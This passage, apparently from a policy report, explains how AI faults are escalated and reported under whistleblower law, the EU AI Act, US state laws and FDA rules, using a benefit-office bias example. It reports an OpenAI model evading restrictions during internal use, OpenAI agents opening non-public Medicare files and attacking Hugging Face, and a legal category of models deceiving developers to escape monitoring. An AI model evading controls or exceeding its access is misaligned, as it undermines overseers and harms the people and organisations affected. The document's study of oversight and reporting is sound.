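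OpenAI responded more quickly to a fault in one of its own models. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an unreleased model trained to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw the model work around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

Staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. They also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, rather than action by action, and can pause the session. They then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next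 several weeks.

The commentator Zvi, on the blog thezvi, praised the pause and the disclosure but objected that OpenAI had resumed use without removing the model's tendency to evade restrictions. The replay partly supports this criticism, because it mainly measured how well the safeguards caught misbehaviour, not how much less often the model attempted it. OpenAI trained the model as well as containing it, but the published account gives no rates showing how well the training worked. A day later, the company disclosed a separate security incident that arose from a model evaluation and involved the AI company Hugging Face, so the pause is poor evidence that OpenAI's controls were adequate in general.

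OpenAI could stop its model more easily than the police or the benefit office could stop theirs. It built and ran the model and employed its users, so it could do this without asking a supplier or leaving the public without a service. A deployer can gain some of the same freedom by starting with few users and keeping the old procedure ready.

### When managers do not act

An escalation path still depends on the people along it, so the analyst needs someone else to report to if the owner at the benefit office rejects the report without giving reasons, or overrides the default and does nothing. This could be an internal auditor or a board member who isn't responsible for the model's results. That person must be able to see the data, demand a written reply, and either order containment or take the matter to somebody who can.

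Staff are unlikely to use such a route if they could lose their jobs for it. The EU's whistleblower directive bans retaliation and requires most employers with at least 50 workers to run a confidential reporting channel. Employers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within about three months. Workers may also go directly to a designated authority. If the fault continued for three months, Form B would cause about 770 more unnecessary checks, so employers should set a much shorter limit for faults they rate high or critical.

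The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, and British law protects disclosures about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health. A model's departure from its documentation may not clearly fall into any of these categories. An analyst who finds an unexplained difference between groups may not know whether it is unlawful, and she shouldn't have to find out before she can report it safely. Employers can cover such cases by promising the same protection to anyone who reports a suspected fault in good faith.

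The Digital Transformation Agency asks agencies to consider anonymous channels for feedback. These can encourage reports from people who would otherwise stay silent, but an investigator may be unable to ask an anonymous reporter for details. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team, where only one or two people could have produced a particular calculation. A confidential channel, in which one trusted recipient knows the reporter's name, often works better for technical findings. The analyst should not send applicants' files through it. A table of false flags by form, with dates and versions, is enough for the recipient to order an independent count.

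## When must a finding be reported outside the organisation?

Most laws that require reports to a regulator are written for severe events, such as a death or a failure of critical infrastructure, so a fault that does modest harm to thousands of people may not have to be reported. Whether the benefit office has to report the form B fault depends on where it operates, the kind of system it uses, and what the fault did to people.

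### Monitoring and serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, but providers don't have to use the template.

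Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the outcomes below. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Article 73* page.

| Outcome | Report due, at the latest |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
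| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if it is a "widespread infringement" |

These are outer limits, and the provider must normally report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or probably did. It can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must also tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause, which is another reason to save the exact versions before attempting a repair.

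Whether an infringement is "widespread" depends on geography. According to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, one form of widespread infringement harms people in at least two member states other than the one where it began. A benefit model that mistreated every applicant in one country would not meet that test, but a supplier's scanning software that lost the same field in three countries might.

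The Act required guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The European Commission (2025) produced a draft that September and took comments until November. The law firm Hunton notes that the draft counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions. Most of the faults in earlier sections therefore meet the first half of the definition, but they must also cause one of the listed outcomes to qualify. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a 2024 article, identifies assessing this threshold uniformly as a key problem.

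### What a deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' own duties. They must monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If they can't reach the provider, the reporting duties in Article 73 apply to them.

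A deployer may have to report a finding even if no one has suffered serious harm. If it has reason to think that a system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when it is used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. This could cover the benefit office's finding, but copying forms by hand while the model keeps running might not count as suspending its use.

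Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short, because the form B fault ran for 40 weeks. An office that kept only 26 weeks of logs could not use them to trace the roughly 800 people who faced unnecessary checks in the first 14 weeks.

These duties do not require deployers to compare groups. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now allows deployers as well as providers to process sensitive data under strict conditions to detect bias, but states that deployers are not obliged to look for it.

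### When the EU duties begin

The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including deployers' duties. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing entitlement to benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

It is less clear whether Articles 72 and 73 apply in practice yet. They are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so their general start date of 2 August 2026 has passed. However, both articles apply to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that define those systems. The most natural reading is that few providers, if any, have to make these reports yet. The Omnibus's schedule for machinery supports this reading, because equivalents of both articles start with the other high-risk rules in August 2028.

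A high-risk system already in use when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefit office's model stays as it is, the office and its supplier may not have to report anything under the Act for more than three years. Equality and data-protection law still apply during that time. For instance, if a fault put one applicant's income in another's record, the office would normally have 72 hours to tell the data-protection regulator.

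### General-purpose models

Some duties already apply to the companies that build the largest language models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty.

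A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. The Act itself doesn't set a number of days for these reports. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

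### The delay before anyone reports

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There was a delay before the incident was discovered and another before notification. Legal deadlines usually limit only the delay before notification, because they start when an organisation becomes aware of the event. Australian privacy law, for example, gives an organisation that suspects a serious breach of personal data 30 days to assess it, but sets no limit on how long the breach can go unnoticed.

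The date from which a reporting deadline runs matters even when discovery is quick. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had likely carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 28 July if it ran from the end of the attack, but on 4 August if it ran from OpenAI's discovery.

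Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the AI Act required a report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether it did. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The wording leaves room for doubt because a break-in counts as a serious incident only if someone can show that it led to one of the outcomes that define the term, such as serious harm to property.

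### The United States

American law has no general equivalent of Article 73. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

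- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

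A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred.

Medical devices have older and broader rules. Manufacturers must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. They have five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. They don't have to report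 malfunctions that hurt nobody.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that instead made discrimination itself the trigger for reporting. It required a deployer that found its high-risk system had caused algorithmic discrimination to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days, and gave developers a similar duty. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it, so deployers should check whether the current text keeps the reporting duty.

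### Three findings compared

The table shows how these rules treat three findings: the benefit group's 8% false-flag rate, a diagnostic model that misses disease more often in one group, and a chatbot's harmless tendency to mention goblins. Its entries hold if the first two systems are ordinary predictive models, the third is one of the largest language models, and the EU's high-risk rules have begun to apply.

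| Rule | 8% false-flag rate | Missed disease in one group | Harmless verbal habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, provider's incident report (Article 73) | Only if the gap breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights | The same; device law covers the harm to health | No |
| EU, deployer's risk notice (Article 26) | Yes, if it may present a risk to fundamental rights | Yes | No |
| EU, general-purpose models (Article 55) | No | No | No |
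| California and New York | No | No | No |
| FDA device rules | No | Yes, if it may have contributed to death or serious injury, or is a malfunction likely to | No |
| Colorado, 2024 text | Yes, if the group is legally protected and the gap unlawful | Probably not, because the law exempted FDA-cleared systems | No |

No regime requires an organisation to report the verbal habit, and none should, although the same investigation could have uncovered a more serious habit spread by the same reward signal. It is harder to decide whether the other two findings must be reported.

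A diagnostic model can meet its specification and still harm a group of patients. Suppose that it detects 80% of cases in a group that makes up a tenth of the people with the disease, and 90% in everyone else. Its overall rate is 89%. If the manufacturer's documentation claims 88%, the model meets its specification, and the manufacturer could argue that it has not malfunctioned. Yet the model misses 200 of every 1,000 cases in the group, compared with 100 of every 1,000 in other patients. The FDA's rule counts inadequate design as a possible cause of injury, but someone has to connect the individual injuries with the group's lower detection rate before reporting them on that basis.

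At the benefit office, the group's 15 excess false flags a week add up to about 780 unnecessary checks a year. None involves a death or a serious injury, and most cause only a delay. An EU provider would have to report them only after concluding that they breached people's rights. Concluding that they were discriminatory requires a legal judgement about whether the group is protected and whether the difference is justified. The supplier in the earlier example could not make that judgement because it never sees the officers' decisions.

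Under a law like California's, the harm from unnecessary checks would not become reportable just because more applicants were affected. If each check cost an applicant $100, the damage would reach $1 billion after 10 million checks, but it still would not qualify because it would not come from a single incident.

EU law on medical devices contains a rule better suited to this kind of harm. Besides serious incidents, manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in less serious ones if it could significantly affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks. They measure the increase against the rate given in the device's documentation, so in principle the rule can cover a fault that has existed since release. But it works for a particular group only if the manufacturer counts that group's incidents separately.

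### Should more reports be mandatory?

The main argument for broader duties is that a regulator can see patterns no single organisation can. If ten benefit offices use the same scanning software, each may regard a small excess of errors as chance, while their combined figures would make the fault obvious. Mandatory reports would also help buyers, who otherwise learn about a fault only if the developer chooses to disclose it, and a developer that does so looks worse than competitors that don't.

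One objection is that the regulator would receive too many false reports. If 1,000 offices each monitored 40 groups and had to report every alarm, the regulator would receive about 3,000 false reports a year, roughly three from each office. Requiring offices to confirm a finding on fresh data first would remove most of them but cause some delay.

A more serious objection is that a duty to report only known problems gives organisations a reason not to look for them. Some hospitals already don't know whether anyone has checked their models for bias, and a law under which they could be penalised for what they found but not for failing to check could make this more common. According to act legal, the Commission's template for general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That addresses part of the problem, but a report can still prompt an investigation or a lawsuit.

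Overlapping rules also add work. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that in sectors with equivalent reporting duties, such as critical infrastructure, the Commission's draft would require Article 73 reports only for violations of fundamental rights. This avoids duplicate reports, but a fault that both injures people and discriminates may still need two reports to different authorities.

For moderate bias, a periodic report would work better than an incident report. A law could require deployers of high-risk systems to measure error rates by group each year and send the regulator the counts, including the number of people in each group. Deployers would then have to report whether or not they had found a fault, so they couldn't avoid reporting by not looking for one. The UK benefits department's published fairness figures show that a large agency can do part of this. A small deployer may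 have too few cases in each group for one year's figures to be reliable, so the regulator would need to pool results from deployers that use the same model.

### Voluntary channels

An organisation with no duty to report a finding can still do so voluntarily. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from anyone about events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Its editors rely on published accounts, so an unpublished table of false flags would not fit well. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draws on news reports and has the same limitation. The AI Vulnerability Database suits the benefit office's finding better because it accepts reports of weaknesses in models and datasets, including weaknesses found by measurement, and does not require a specific accident. The FDA takes voluntary reports about medical devices from patients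 and clinicians, and California's emergency services office must let the public report critical safety incidents.

Help Net Security describes three channels for reporting to the AI Office. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach by a provider or deployer that the office supervises, but must give a name and contact details. The office may forward the complaint to a national authority. Companies that build on another company's general-purpose model can complain that the provider has broken its obligations. People who work with a provider can report anonymously through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there without revealing who they are. National authorities supervise most public agencies' systems, so an analyst at the benefit office probably couldn't use that inbox and would have to report her finding to them.
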